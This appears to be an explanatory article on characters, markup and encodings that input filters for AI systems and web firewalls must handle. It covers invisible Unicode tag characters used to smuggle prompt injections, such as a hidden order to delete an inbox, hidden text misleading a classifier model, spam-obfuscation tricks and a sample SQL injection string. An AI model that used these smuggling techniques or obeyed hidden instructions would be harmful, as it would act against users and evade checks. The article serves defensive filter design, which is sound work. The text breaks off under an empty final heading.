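# Characters, markup and encodings that legitimate text needs and attackers exploit in AI input filters

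## What an input filter sees, and why some characters cannot simply be banned

Some characters are harmless in one message and part of an attack in the next, which makes them hard to handle for software that screens text before an AI system reads it. The emoji for the flag of England is a black flag followed by invisible characters that spell out a region code. The Amazon Web Services post *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes an ordinary-looking email in which characters from the same invisible set spell out an order to delete the whole inbox. The recipient can't see the order, but an assistant built on a large language model (LLM) may read it while summarising the email, and carry it out.

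The invisible characters are dual-use tokens: characters, sequences, markup or encodings that legitimate content needs and attackers can also exploit. The hidden order is a prompt injection, which is text intended to make an AI system that reads it follow an attacker's instructions. An input filter is any step that inspects or changes text before an AI system or another program acts on it. The crudest policy is blanket blocking, which rejects or deletes every occurrence of a token. Context-sensitive allowlisting permits a token only in the positions, sequences or fields where legitimate use requires it. For example, it would allow the invisible characters after a black flag but block them in the middle of a sentence. A false block occurs when a filter rejects or damages legitimate input.

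Many characters can be banned without harming legitimate text. Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all the world's writing systems, uses numbers called code points, written like U+200C, and some of these don't belong in a message. *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets* (Bray and Hoffman, 2024), a draft standard for internet protocols, lists surrogates (half-characters that mean nothing alone), control codes and noncharacters as problematic. A protocol can safely reject noncharacters, but control codes need more care because they include the tab and the line break.

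### One string in four views

The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "paypal" spelled with the Cyrillic letter а (U+0430) in place of the Latin a. The two spellings are confusables, meaning they look alike but have different code points.

| View | Latin letters only | With Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes (UTF-8, in hexadecimal) | 70 61 79 70 61 6C | 70 D0 B0 79 70 D0 B0 6C |
| Code points | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C | U+0070 U+0430 U+0079 U+0070 U+0430 U+006C |
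| Screen | paypal | pаypаl |
| Model tokens | one or a few familiar pieces | usually more and smaller pieces |

Disks store text as bytes, and networks carry it as bytes. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter and two for a Cyrillic one, so the second string is two bytes longer although both have six code points. A font turns code points into glyphs, the shapes on the screen, and in most fonts the two letters have the same shape.

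A language model receives the text in yet another form. A program called a tokeniser first splits it into model tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary and are unrelated to dual-use tokens. A common word may be a single unit, but a word that mixes alphabets is almost always split into several. Different models split text in different places.

So a filter that searches for the code points of "paypal" finds no match in the altered string, though a customer still sees the payment company's name. The model receives an unusual sequence of tokens but may well recognize the name anyway.

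A person reading a text cannot see the invisible characters in it, but the model still receives them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists several kinds that take up bytes without appearing on the screen, including variation selectors, which choose between forms of the character before them, and bidi controls, which change the display order of text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. They are invisible by design. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Implementation Guidelines*, such characters have no glyph of their own and only affect how others look, so software that does not support one should draw nothing. Tag characters, the invisible set in the flag example, run from U+E0000 to U+E007F and mirror the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* reproduced an early report that GPT 4.0 and Claude Opus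 could make sense of them, and AWS states that many models can recognise them.

### What normalisation merges and what it leaves alone

Legitimate software can also write the same word in two ways. The letter Ç, for example, can be a single code point or a plain C followed by a combining cedilla. Normalisation converts equivalent encodings to one standard form before the text is compared. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2025) sets out four forms, of which filters mostly use NFC and NFKC.

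NFC turns C plus cedilla into Ç. It breaks every character into its parts, sorts the accents into a fixed order, and recombines the parts wherever the standard provides a combined character. It rarely causes harm because it merges only text that should look and behave the same everywhere.

NFKC also merges characters that share an identity but differ in appearance. Full-width letters, which East Asian typography uses to match the width of Chinese characters, become ordinary letters, and the one-character ligature ﬁ becomes f and i. But appearance sometimes carries meaning. NFKC changes i⁹ to i9 and, by the same rule, 2⁵ to 25. Whistler warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

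Neither form changes the Cyrillic а in "paypal". *Unicode Security Considerations* (Davis and Suignard, 2010) explains that Unicode keeps such letters separate because older encodings often did, and text has to survive conversion to Unicode and back. The letters also behave differently. A Greek ν can look like a Latin v, but its capital is Ν. Most invisible characters also pass through NFKC unchanged, and the Unicode Consortium's procedure for finding confusables removes them in a separate step after normalising. A developer who relies on NFKC alone has covered circled and full-width letters but little else that an attacker would want.

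Joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised, as Whistler points out. For example, if the first ends in "a" and the second begins with a combining circumflex, NFC requires the pair to become "â". Software that builds a prompt by normalising a user's message and a retrieved document separately, then joining them, should normalise the result again.

### Reading the text as the next program will

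The approved 2010 version of *Unicode Security Considerations* calls the checking step a gatekeeper. Suppose the gatekeeper looks for the word "delete". It passes the same word in circled letters, ⓓⓔⓛⓔⓣⓔ, because those are different code points. A later component then applies NFKC normalization, which turns the circled letters into plain ones, and the system receives the word the gatekeeper was meant to block. This problem remains, although according to the Unicode Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report* notice, the document has not been maintained since 2014 and parts of its advice may conflict with newer standards.

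The remedy is to normalise text before matching it and to convert nothing afterwards. Avoiding later conversions is the hard part, because they happen in places that few people think of as part of the security system. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, notes that some platforms unintentionally convert text as it enters a database. A program that translates Unicode into an older character set may replace ⓔ with the nearest letter, a plain e. Length checks also belong after normalisation, because it can make text longer. The single Arabic code point U+FDFA, for example, becomes 18 code points under NFKC.

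A filter must interpret text the same way as the program behind it, and normalising is one case of this rule. Early UTF-8 decoders accepted more than one byte sequence for a backslash. A filter that looked only for the normal byte let the longer sequence through, and the decoder behind it produced a backslash, which can give access to a different directory. The Unicode Consortium fixed this by forbidding conformant software to interpret the longer sequence.

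Nobody can do the same for a language model. A filter can run the model's own tokeniser and get the same units, but no table lists the odd spellings that the model will interpret as "delete". The developer also has to decide which version of the text to pass on. If the filter checks a normalised copy and forwards the original, the model receives i⁹ intact, but the filter hasn't checked the text in that form. Forwarding the normalised copy removes that difference but ruins the formula.

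### Five responses and the damage each does

When a filter finds a dual-use token, it can reject the input, delete the token, escape it, allow it in certain contexts, or count it as evidence in a score.

Rejection is the easiest option to reason about because the model never receives altered text. But it blocks a legitimate sender's whole message over one character, often without telling them which one. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering service for AI applications, can block prompts that contain tag characters, and AWS tells customers to test the setting on their expected traffic for false positives. A football fan's message with an English flag emoji would be a false positive, because that emoji contains tag characters.

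Deleting characters is in some ways worse than rejecting the message, because the text changes without either side knowing. AWS accepts that its own deletion code can turn some flag emoji plain black. In Persian, deleting an invisible joiner, which controls whether neighbouring letters connect, can turn one word into another. Deletion can also create the text the filter was meant to catch. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, the string "deXlete", where X stands for a noncharacter, passes the filter but becomes "delete" if a later step silently drops the X. Sivonen (2018) likewise argued in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements* that removing malformed pieces of text is more dangerous than signalling an error or marking the spot with U+FFFD, the replacement character �.

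AWS found the same fault in a commonly recommended Java function for removing tag characters. Java stores each tag character as two surrogates. When the function deletes a tag character that stands between two stray surrogates, the strays become adjacent and form a new tag character. AWS's corrected version therefore repeats the deletion until nothing changes, and deletes stray surrogates as well. As printed, however, it also wrongly deletes U+1D800 and its neighbours, which are symbols for writing sign languages, because it cuts each code point down to its last 16 bits before testing for a surrogate.

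Escaping keeps the character but writes it in a form that the next program treats as plain data. In HTML, for example, `&#x24D4;` stands for ⓔ. The original character can be recovered, whereas U+FFFD shows only that a character was there. But if a program escapes the text twice or fails to reverse the escape, readers see codes in the middle of a sentence. Escaping also protects a language model less than it protects a browser, because a model can often interpret the escaped form.

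Allowing a token only in the right context requires a definition of that context. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed one for invisible characters. Under their definition, a variation selector is misplaced unless it directly follows a character it could modify, and a tag character is misplaced outside a valid emoji tag sequence. An invisible character that repeats the one before it is almost always misplaced, except for tag characters, because the codes they spell can contain double letters. They recommended that software show a misplaced character as a missing glyph instead of ignoring it, partly because of prompt injection. Unicode 18.0 added recommendations to make improper uses of variation selectors visible (Unicode Consortium, *ICU 79 Released*, 2026).

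Rules of this kind fail on legitimate uses that their authors did not foresee, and they become outdated. Unicode 18.0, released in September 2026, added 13,007 characters, including currency signs for the UAE dirham and the Omani rial. A filter that allows only characters listed in last year's tables will block a price list that uses either sign.

A filter can instead score the text, with each unusual character or other feature raising or lowering the total, so a lone Cyrillic letter need not block anything. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false block does. Scoring can still block honest people whose normal writing has several unusual features at once, such as a bilingual customer who pastes a formula into a complaint, and it is hard to tell them which character to change.

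### Identifiers and free text

Much of the published advice on dangerous characters concerns identifiers, and it does a lot of harm when developers apply it to prose. An identifier is a string that refers to one specific thing in an application, such as a domain name, a user name or a variable in a program. Davis and Suignard (2025), in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, recommend tight limits on identifiers because people must be able to tell one from another. An application typically starts from the set C of characters that its identifier syntax supports, keeps those that Unicode marks as allowed, and adds back any exceptions that it needs:

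C′ = (C ∩ Allowed) ∪ Exception

A programming language might list the dollar sign as an exception. Even in identifiers, a blanket ban can cause problems, because some common words in certain languages cannot be written correctly without joiners. But the general method is sound for identifiers, and Davis and Suignard add that excluding a character from them does not affect its use in ordinary documents.

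Free text has no predefined set of allowed characters. A rule that allows only one alphabet per string is sensible for many user names, but it would reject a Russian sentence that mentions XML or an English one about Toys-Я-Us.

The email line `"Joey" <joe31834@gmail.com>` contains both kinds of text. Under the Unicode Consortium's security profile for email, the part before the @ sign must be in NFKC and must not contain bidi controls. The name in quotation marks only has to be in NFC and may mix scripts and include emoji, but it must not contain bidi controls that could reorder text outside the quotation marks.

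A prompt or a retrieved web page is free text with identifiers scattered through it, such as links, file names and tool names. The email profile has a useful precedent for handling identifiers in free text. When software finds an address in running text that fails the strict test, the profile advises against turning it into a link. The text stays as its author typed it, but the reader cannot click on the address.

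## Spam filters and the price of a false block

In the early 2000s most mail filters looked for particular words, and spammers learned to disguise those words from filters while keeping them readable to people. Graham-Cumming (2003) collected the tricks in *The Spammer's Compendium* while writing POPFile, a free mail-sorting program. Formatted email is written in HTML, the markup language of web pages, and one trick was to split a word with an HTML comment, a note that mail programs don't display. `milli<!-- xe64 -->onaire` appears as "millionaire", but a program searching the source finds two separate fragments. Other spammers spaced the letters out, as in M O R T G A G E, or added harmless words in white type on a white background.

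Spammers and legitimate senders both use HTML comments, spaced-out letters and white text. Newsletter templates are full of comments, people space out letters in headings, and white type is normal on a dark banner.

Rejoining split words is a small fix but easy to get wrong. SpamBayes, another free filter, originally replaced each comment with a blank, so the words stayed split. Peters (2002), in *Cute spam trick*, noticed this in a loan advertisement and changed the program to join the pieces. The filter could then read "refinance", "equity" and "debt", and it scored the message at the high end of the spam range. A later bug report for SpamBayes (2003) described comments that the sender never closed. The filter skipped most of the message, while the mail program showed all of it.

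Peters wrote in *Suggestion for HTML analysis* (2003) that the general aim of SpamBayes was to score what the user sees. POPFile took the same approach by deleting comments, merging spaced-out letters into words, and comparing the text colour with the background colour.

Once a filter can undo a trick, it can also treat the trick as evidence of spam, because few legitimate senders split a word like "mortgage" in two. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, examined 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had gathered between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% still contained some trick, but some spammers had realised that tricks made their messages easier to spot. Splitting words with comments was in decline, while invisible text remained popular. By 2006 the collection of tricks had grown to 55, according to Graham-Cumming (2006), in *SPUTR*.

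### The case for banning HTML mail

A simpler answer was to refuse HTML altogether. In January 2003 Perry Metzger suggested this for a mailing list on internet history, claiming that 95% of spam contained HTML and 95% of legitimate list mail did not. The NetBSD mailing lists, which Metzger helped run, already held HTML messages until someone approved them. Touch (2003), in *spam*, replied "We will not block HTML", because blocking it would create more false blocks for someone to check by hand. David Skoll, in *HTML e-mail is unspeakably evil*, argued that deleting the tags wasn't enough, because some tags hide the text between them, so a filter has to know what each tag does. Many sites already refused all .exe attachments, and Skoll expected HTML to be banned too.

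Outside technical mailing lists, though, people's mail programs usually produced HTML. Mikesell (2003), in *Rewarding plaintext*, put HTML at 90% or more of incoming mail, excluding mailing lists and program-generated messages. True (2003), in *how spambayes handles image-only spams*, reported that customers of a commercial filter received large amounts of legitimate HTML mail and complained when the filter misclassified it. A 2002 SpamAssassin bug report, *HTML or base64-encoded msgs get mangled SPAM*, describes subscribers' newsletters being marked as spam and made unreadable. Many of the people a ban would have hurt had never chosen HTML, and Peters, in *Bytes/words ratio* (2003), gave this as the reason for not penalising it. Peters had siblings whom the project would affect only if somebody else's filter wrongly blocked their mail.

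The developers' counts show that a tag's value as evidence of spam depended on the mailbox. A contributor to *how spambayes handles image-only spams* found the paragraph tag `<p>` in 61.5% of legitimate messages and 66.0% of spam, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. Yerazunis, in the same thread, had counted it 49 times in spam and never in legitimate mail, and both counts were probably accurate for the mail they came from.

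### How Graham's filter scored a word

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham also began with simple rules. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly caught 1.2% of his legitimate mail. He spent about six months on rules like this and found that the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and that stricter filters produced more false blocks. He then used the mail itself to calculate how much weight to give each word.

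His filter starts from two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail. It splits them into words and word-like strings such as prices and colour codes. (Graham calls these tokens, but they are neither dual-use tokens nor model tokens, so "words" will do here.) It drops HTML comments without treating them as gaps, so "millionaire" comes out whole. Suppose a word occurs b times in the spam and g times in the legitimate mail, and the collections hold B and G messages. The word's spam probability is

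p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

The filter caps each of the two ratios at 1, keeps p, the word's spam probability, between 0.01 and 0.99, and ignores words too rare to judge. The factor of 2 on the legitimate count deliberately biases the filter against false blocks. A word that occurs 40 times in 4,000 spams and 20 times in 4,000 legitimate messages gets a probability of 0.5, although it is twice as common in spam.

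When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5, in either direction, and combines them:

P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p₁₅))

This is Bayes' rule with two simplifications. It treats the words as independent, and it assumes that a message is equally likely to be spam or legitimate before its words are considered. Graham blocked a message when P was above 0.9.

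Words typical of legitimate mail count as much as words typical of spam. One spam message contained "madam", with a spam probability of 0.99, and "shortest", with one of about 0.047. Those two alone would combine to 0.83, below the limit. All fifteen words together came to 0.9027, just above it, so the filter caught the message.

Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false blocks. It also picked up clues he would never have thought of. For example, ff0000, the code for bright red, was as strong a sign of spam as any pornographic word. The filter still lets through a friend who writes in red if the rest of the message looks like a friend's, whereas a ban on red type would block it.

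### Where the word stands

The 2002 filter gave a word the same value wherever it occurred in a message. Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, labelled words found in the subject line, the sender and recipient lines, the return address and links. The filter then counted "free" in a subject line separately from "free" in the body.

| Where "free" occurs | Spam probability |
|---|---|
| Anywhere (2002 filter) | 0.7602 |
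| Body | 0.6546 |
| Sender line | 0.7636 |
| Link | 0.9091 |
| Subject line | 0.9782 |

The gap is clearer when expressed as odds. A probability of 0.9782 means odds of about 45 to 1 that the message is spam, while 0.6546 means less than 2 to 1. The older filter used about 3 to 1 in both places, so it overestimated the chance of spam when someone wrote "are you free on Thursday?" and underestimated it when a subject line offered free pills.

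Graham also began to distinguish capitals from small letters and to count exclamation marks as parts of words. The filter's vocabulary grew from about 23,000 words to about 187,000, so words in new emails more often had no exact match. When that happened, the filter looked up less specific versions, such as the same word without the exclamation mark or the subject label, and used the one whose spam probability was furthest from 0.5.

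In the month to 10 January 2003, the new filter missed 4 of about 1,750 spams. It also produced three false blocks. The serious one was a message from someone in Egypt, typed entirely in capitals, which the old filter would have let through because it ignored capitals. Graham called this a bug because the filter had counted a single habit, writing in capitals, once for every word. Altogether he had five false blocks in about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, but he did not trust this figure because the sample was so small. He made all these changes together and tested them on one person's mail, so the results don't show how much the position labels contributed.

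### Putting a price on the false block

Graham thought that for most users losing a legitimate message was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, had already built such a judgement into the arithmetic in 2000. They let a false block cost λ times as much as a missed spam. If a message has probability p of being spam, blocking it has an expected cost of λ(1−p) and delivering it has an expected cost of p. Blocking is cheaper when

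p > λ/(1+λ)

Graham's limit of 0.9 corresponds to λ = 9, which fits his "ten times" quite well.

The value of λ depends on what happens to blocked mail. Androutsopoulos and colleagues used 999 for a filter that deletes it, since the sender may never find out. They used 9 for a filter that returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address with the answer to a simple riddle, which keeps out machines. They used 1 for the same filter when the recipient doesn't care about the extra work for the sender. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* adds a milder option, a filter that only flags suspected spam and leaves it in the mailbox.

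To judge a filter as a whole they defined the total cost ratio:

total cost ratio = number of spams / (λ × false blocks + missed spams)

The numerator is the cost with no filter, when every spam message arrives. A ratio of 5 means the filter cuts the cost to a fifth, and a ratio below 1 means the user would be better off without it.

One experiment tested a Bayesian filter on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list mixed with 481 spams. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) repeated the test on 618 personal messages and 481 spams, and also tested the 58 hand-written keyword patterns that came with Microsoft Outlook 2000. One pattern looked for messages containing ",000", "!!" and "$" together. The table gives the best total cost ratio for each filter.

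| λ | Block above | Bayesian filter, linguistics list | Bayesian filter, personal mail | Outlook patterns, personal mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.66 | 4.95 | 2.01 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3.94 | 2.83 | 1.40 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 2.86 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The bottom row shows why a filter that deletes mail is hard to justify. The test contains 481 spams, so having no filter counts as 481 errors. A single false block counts as 999, which makes the filter worse than no filter. The ratio of 2.86 comes from a version that made no false blocks, which happened only when it used exactly 300 words as evidence and all of the training mail. Other versions, with about 99.4% of their blocks correct, scored 0.23 on the same messages. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted what it blocked, but worked well if senders had a way to try again.

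### When a context rule beats a ban

The same reasoning applies to the choice between blanket blocking and context-sensitive allowlisting. Let q be the share of attacks among inputs that contain a particular dual-use token. A missed attack counts as a loss of 1 and a false block as a loss of λ.

A ban stops every one of these attacks but also blocks every legitimate input, so its average cost per input is λ(1−q). A context rule makes both kinds of mistake. If it blocks a share f of the legitimate inputs and misses a share m of the attacks, its average cost is λf(1−q) + mq. The context rule is cheaper when λf(1−q) + mq is less than λ(1−q), which simplifies to

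m·q < λ(1−q)(1−f)

The left side is the harm from attacks that the rule lets in, and the right side is the value of the legitimate inputs that the ban would block without the rule.

If an assistant can send email or delete files, a missed attack may do far more damage than a false block. As an example with invented numbers, suppose λ = 0.01, so that one missed attack is as bad as 100 false blocks, and the rule has f = 0.02 and m = 0.05.

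| Share of attacks, q | m·q | λ(1−q)(1−f) | Cost of rule per 10,000 inputs | Cost of ban per 10,000 inputs | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0096 | 12 | 98 | Context rule |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.0049 | 251 | 50 | Ban |

Losses are measured in units of one missed attack. With these values, the two policies have equal losses when q is about 0.16. The calculation leaves out the work of building and maintaining the context rule. Counting that work would favour the ban, especially for a token that few legitimate users need. The calculation also assumes that an attacker who can't use the banned token gives up. If the attacker can switch to another token, the ban is less useful than calculated.

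A ban may also be better than no filter and still be the wrong choice. Letting everything through gives an average loss of q per input, so a ban is better than no filter whenever q exceeds λ/(1+λ), the same threshold as before. With λ = 0.01, that threshold is about 1%. At q = 0.02, the ban is better than no filter, but its average loss is eight times that of the context rule.

The balance is very different for email, because a missed spam is a nuisance and a lost message can be a disaster. With the same invented error rates and λ = 9, a ban on HTML would be worthwhile only if more than 99.4% of HTML messages were spam. Based on Metzger's percentages, the share would be 95% in a stream with equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail. With λ = 1, the break-even point is also about 95%. That may be why holding HTML mail for approval suited the NetBSD lists, where a false block meant a delay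 and a little work for a moderator.

### Innocent words

The missed-attack rate m changes after the designer measures it. Bayesian filters give credit for innocent words, so spammers began adding them. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well this worked, using 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. They trained a naive Bayes filter, the type Androutsopoulos and colleagues had tested, and a maximum-entropy filter, which learns its word weights by a different method and made fewer errors when not under attack.

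Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried it. Words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked much better. With the best lists, adding 112 words got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and adding 149 got half past the other filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones were blocked needed only 29 and 9 words, respectively, but finding them took more than 60,000 test messages for each filter. The filter that was more accurate when not under attack was easier to defeat once the attacker could test it.

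In a further experiment, these attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. In the example above with q = 0.02, the context rule has a lower expected loss than the ban until it misses about 48% of attacks, so even a 63% cut would make the ban the better choice.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found. When they added attacked messages to the training mail, both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before. This works if the defender retrains faster than spammers find new words, and Lowd and Meek said they assumed and hoped that would be so. Graham had proposed giving each user a separate filter, so that a spammer who got past one would learn little about the others. Lowd and Meek didn't test that idea, because they had too few labelled messages per user and trained one filter for everybody.

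Such tampering can also hurt people who have nothing to do with spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews an experiment in which a poisoned filter became biased towards classifying messages as spam and blocked more legitimate mail. One proposed countermeasure was to treat common words as neutral, because any attacker can guess them, and to rely on words specific to the user's correspondence.

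### Hidden text in 2025 and 2026

Spammers still use invisible text, as they did in 2003 when they split words with HTML comments. They now hide it mostly with CSS, the language that controls the layout of HTML, by making type tiny or transparent or telling the mail program not to display it. In January 2025, Cisco Talos' *Seasoning email threats with hidden text salting* described how spammers used this method to keep filters from recognising brand names. A phishing campaign in 2026 used invisible tag characters instead. HTML comments now also reach coding agents, which can read what a browser leaves out.

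Cisco Talos' follow-up report, *Too salty to handle*, covers monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025. In one English phishing email, hidden French words misled Microsoft's language detection. The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the full HTML source of a phishing message. The model correctly classed the message as a request for action, but after they added a little hidden text, it classed the same message as an attempt to schedule a meeting.

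A ban on hidden content would still block a lot of legitimate mail. Cisco Talos searched messages that customers had reclassified in August 2025 for nine CSS settings that can hide content, and found them much more often in spam than in legitimate mail. But marketing emails use the same settings for tracking images, and many newsletters contain separate layouts for phones and computers and hide the unused one. Talos included these uses in its count, so it can't be used as a count of attacks.

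Cisco Talos recommends detecting hidden text and, more importantly, removing it before the filter evaluates the message. This is Graham-Cumming's rule from 2003, that a filter shouldn't process text the user can't see. Removing hidden text avoids most of the false blocks that banning it would cause, because the filter can work on a cleaned copy while the newsletter arrives with both layouts intact. An AI assistant that later summarises the newsletter also needs the cleaned copy.

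## The apostrophe in web firewalls and role markers in chat prompts

An online shop that looks up a customer named Smith might send its database this query, written in SQL, the usual language for database commands:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The apostrophes mark where the surname starts and stops. If the shop's program pastes O'Brien into the same place, the database takes the surname to be O, can't make sense of the letters that follow, and returns an error. An attacker can supply something that does make sense. With `' OR '1'='1` in the surname field, the query becomes

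`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '' OR '1'='1'`

The first apostrophe ends the data, so the text after it becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer. This string is the standard textbook example of SQL injection.

Many sites use a web application firewall, which inspects each request before it reaches the site's own program. A firewall that banned apostrophes would stop this string, but it would also block people named O'Brien or D'Angelo and delivery notes such as "don't ring the bell". Some SQL injection would still get through, because a query that expects a number has no apostrophes around the value, so an attacker doesn't need one to end the value.

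### How the Core Rule Set adds up a score

The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of detection rules for firewall engines such as ModSecurity and Coraza. OWASP is a nonprofit organisation for software security. Most of the rules are patterns that the engine compares with parts of the request, such as form fields and cookies. According to the CRS project's *Anomaly Scoring*, a match only adds points: 5 if the rule is critical, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. Once all the request rules have run, the firewall by default blocks the request if

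5 × critical + 4 × error + 3 × warning + 2 × notice ≥ 5

One critical match or a warning plus a notice is therefore enough. *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 part 4 scoring* (2026) confirms that version 4 keeps the same point values.

A second setting, the paranoia level, determines which rules run. Each level adds rules to those of the level below. The CRS project's *Paranoia Levels* describes them roughly as follows.

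| Level | Intended for | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | Every web server | Hardly any |
| 2 | Sites with real user data, such as a shop | Some |
| 3 | Online banking | Many |
| 4 | An organisation's "crown jewels" | A large number |

The levels date from 2016, when OWASP volunteers wanted somewhere to put rules that the project had removed from the default set to reduce false alarms. Comments in Debian's copy of the SQL injection rules from CRS 3.3.9 (*REQUEST-942-APPLICATION-ATTACK-SQLI.conf*) record later moves of the same kind. The maintainers moved the keywords "alter" and "union" to level 2 because of false alarms, and a pattern for "having" to level 3 because it kept matching English prose.

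The CRS project advises administrators with too many false blocks to lower the paranoia level rather than raise the threshold, because some attacks are covered by far fewer rules than others. More than 50 rules look for SQL injection, so a real attack often scores 15 or 20, but a rarer attack may match only one rule and score no more than 5. Hosting companies don't all follow this advice, and their defaults vary enough that two shops using the OWASP rules can treat the same customer very differently. Cloudflare sets its default threshold for these rules at 40, while Google Cloud's *Preconfigured WAF rules overview* describes a strict default, equivalent to paranoia level 4.

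### Scoring a surname and an attack

The table shows the total score at each level for three inputs in a form field, worked out by hand from the SQL injection rules in Debian's copy.

| Level | `O'Brien` | `O'Brien's parcel` | `' OR '1'='1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 38 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 41 |

At level 1, the attack string matches one critical rule, 942100, which uses a grammar check called libinjection, and that match is enough for a block. Level 2 adds 28 points. Rule 942110 adds 3 because the field begins with an apostrophe, and rule 942130 adds 5 because the same value appears on both sides of an equals sign. Four more critical rules match other parts of the string, such as an apostrophe followed by "or" and a digit.

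None of these rules matches O'Brien, because its single apostrophe has letters on both sides. But rule 942511, at level 3, matches two apostrophes separated by 2 to 29 letters, spaces or similar characters. In "O'Brien's parcel" it matches 'Brien' and adds 5 points, so the firewall blocks the message. According to its own comment, the rule is prone to false positives in natural text. At level 4, rule 942432 adds another 3 points for any field with two special characters.

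Level 4 also blocks the surname, despite its score of 0 in the table. Rule 920273, a general CRS rule in a different file, allows only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks in a field, not including the apostrophe. An apostrophe therefore adds 5 points, so the strictest level effectively bans it.

A message can look like SQL even without an apostrophe. At level 2, rule 942390 matches "or" followed by a number, with or without an equals sign. A request for delivery "in 4 or 5 days" therefore scores 5, and the customer gets an error page.

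### Checking the grammar with libinjection

Nick Galbreath wrote libinjection because he thought lists of patterns had become unmanageable. Dark Reading's *Simplifying SQL Injection Detection* reports a talk in which he called them "regular expression soup" that was bound to miss attacks and flag harmless input.

His program divides the input into the elements of SQL and writes one character for each: s for a quoted string, 1 for a number, n for a bare word, o for an operator such as =, and & for a logical operator such as OR. The first few characters form a fingerprint. Because the input could land in different parts of a query, the program tries more than one starting point, including one just inside a quoted string. From there, `' OR '1'='1` is an empty string, a logical operator, a string, an operator and a string, which gives s&sos. O'Brien gives sn, a string and then a stray word, which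 does not begin a working command.

The source code in CentOS's *libinjection sqli* shows that the program then looks up the fingerprint in a list of known attacks and, if it finds a match, runs additional checks to rule out false alarms. It reports an injection only if the input fails both tests. The apostrophe counts only for its grammatical role, so the rule depends on context in a fairly strict sense.

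Libinjection still depends on receiving the right text. In Lightrun's bug report *sqli id942100 false positive on combination of two chars*, a site owner reports that the libinjection rule blocked a login by someone called Игорь (Igor). The name has no apostrophe, and the log contains the fingerprint 1ov, which stands for a number, an operator and a variable.

The code points of the name suggest that the firewall checked the grammar of an altered string instead of what Igor typed. They are U+0418, U+0433, U+043E, U+0440 and U+044C. ModSecurity's decoding step can cut a code point down to its last two hexadecimal digits, which here leaves an invisible control character followed by `3>@L`. In SQL those characters are a number, a "greater than" sign and a variable called @L, exactly as logged.

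### Exceptions for one field

CRS administrators deal with false alarms by writing rule exclusions, which switch off a rule for part of a site. The CRS project's *False Positives and Tuning* gives the example of WordPress, a blogging program that lets authors use HTML. At level 2, a heading tag in the post field sets off a rule against malicious scripts. WordPress already restricts the tags an author can use, so the administrator can disable this rule for that field and leave it on everywhere else. An exclusion can also apply to one field at one web address.

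The shop's sensible choice would be to exclude rule 942511 from the delivery-note field. At level 3, "O'Brien's parcel" would then score 0, while the attack string in the same field would still score 33. This context-sensitive allowlisting removes very little protection here because so many other rules cover the same attack.

The CRS project expects tuning a level 4 installation to take many weeks. It recommends running the rules of the next level up without counting their points, so that administrators can find the false alarms before they affect any customer. Christian Folini's netnea tutorial, *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, proposes starting an existing site with a threshold of 10,000 and lowering it as administrators add exclusions. Folini also admits that an alarm he once used to demonstrate an exclusion in a workshop turned out to be a real attack.

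The CRS project's *Running CRS rules only on certain parameters* (2017) shows how administrators can instead switch the SQL injection rules off by default and apply them only to chosen fields, such as the search box on a product page. This produces fewer false blocks, but the rules don't protect any field the administrator forgets.

False alarms can put passwords in log files as well as block requests, because the firewall logs the text that caused the alarm. A user whose password is "/bin/bash" has it logged at every login. Ordinary language also repeatedly triggers rules meant to catch attacks. In the forum post *ModSecurity + CRS 4.19.0 blocking JSON POST*, an administrator reports that the firewall blocked a request because a text field began with "Make", which is also the name of a Unix command. The field was called `params.system`, so it may well have held a chatbot's instructions.

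### Listing what a field may contain

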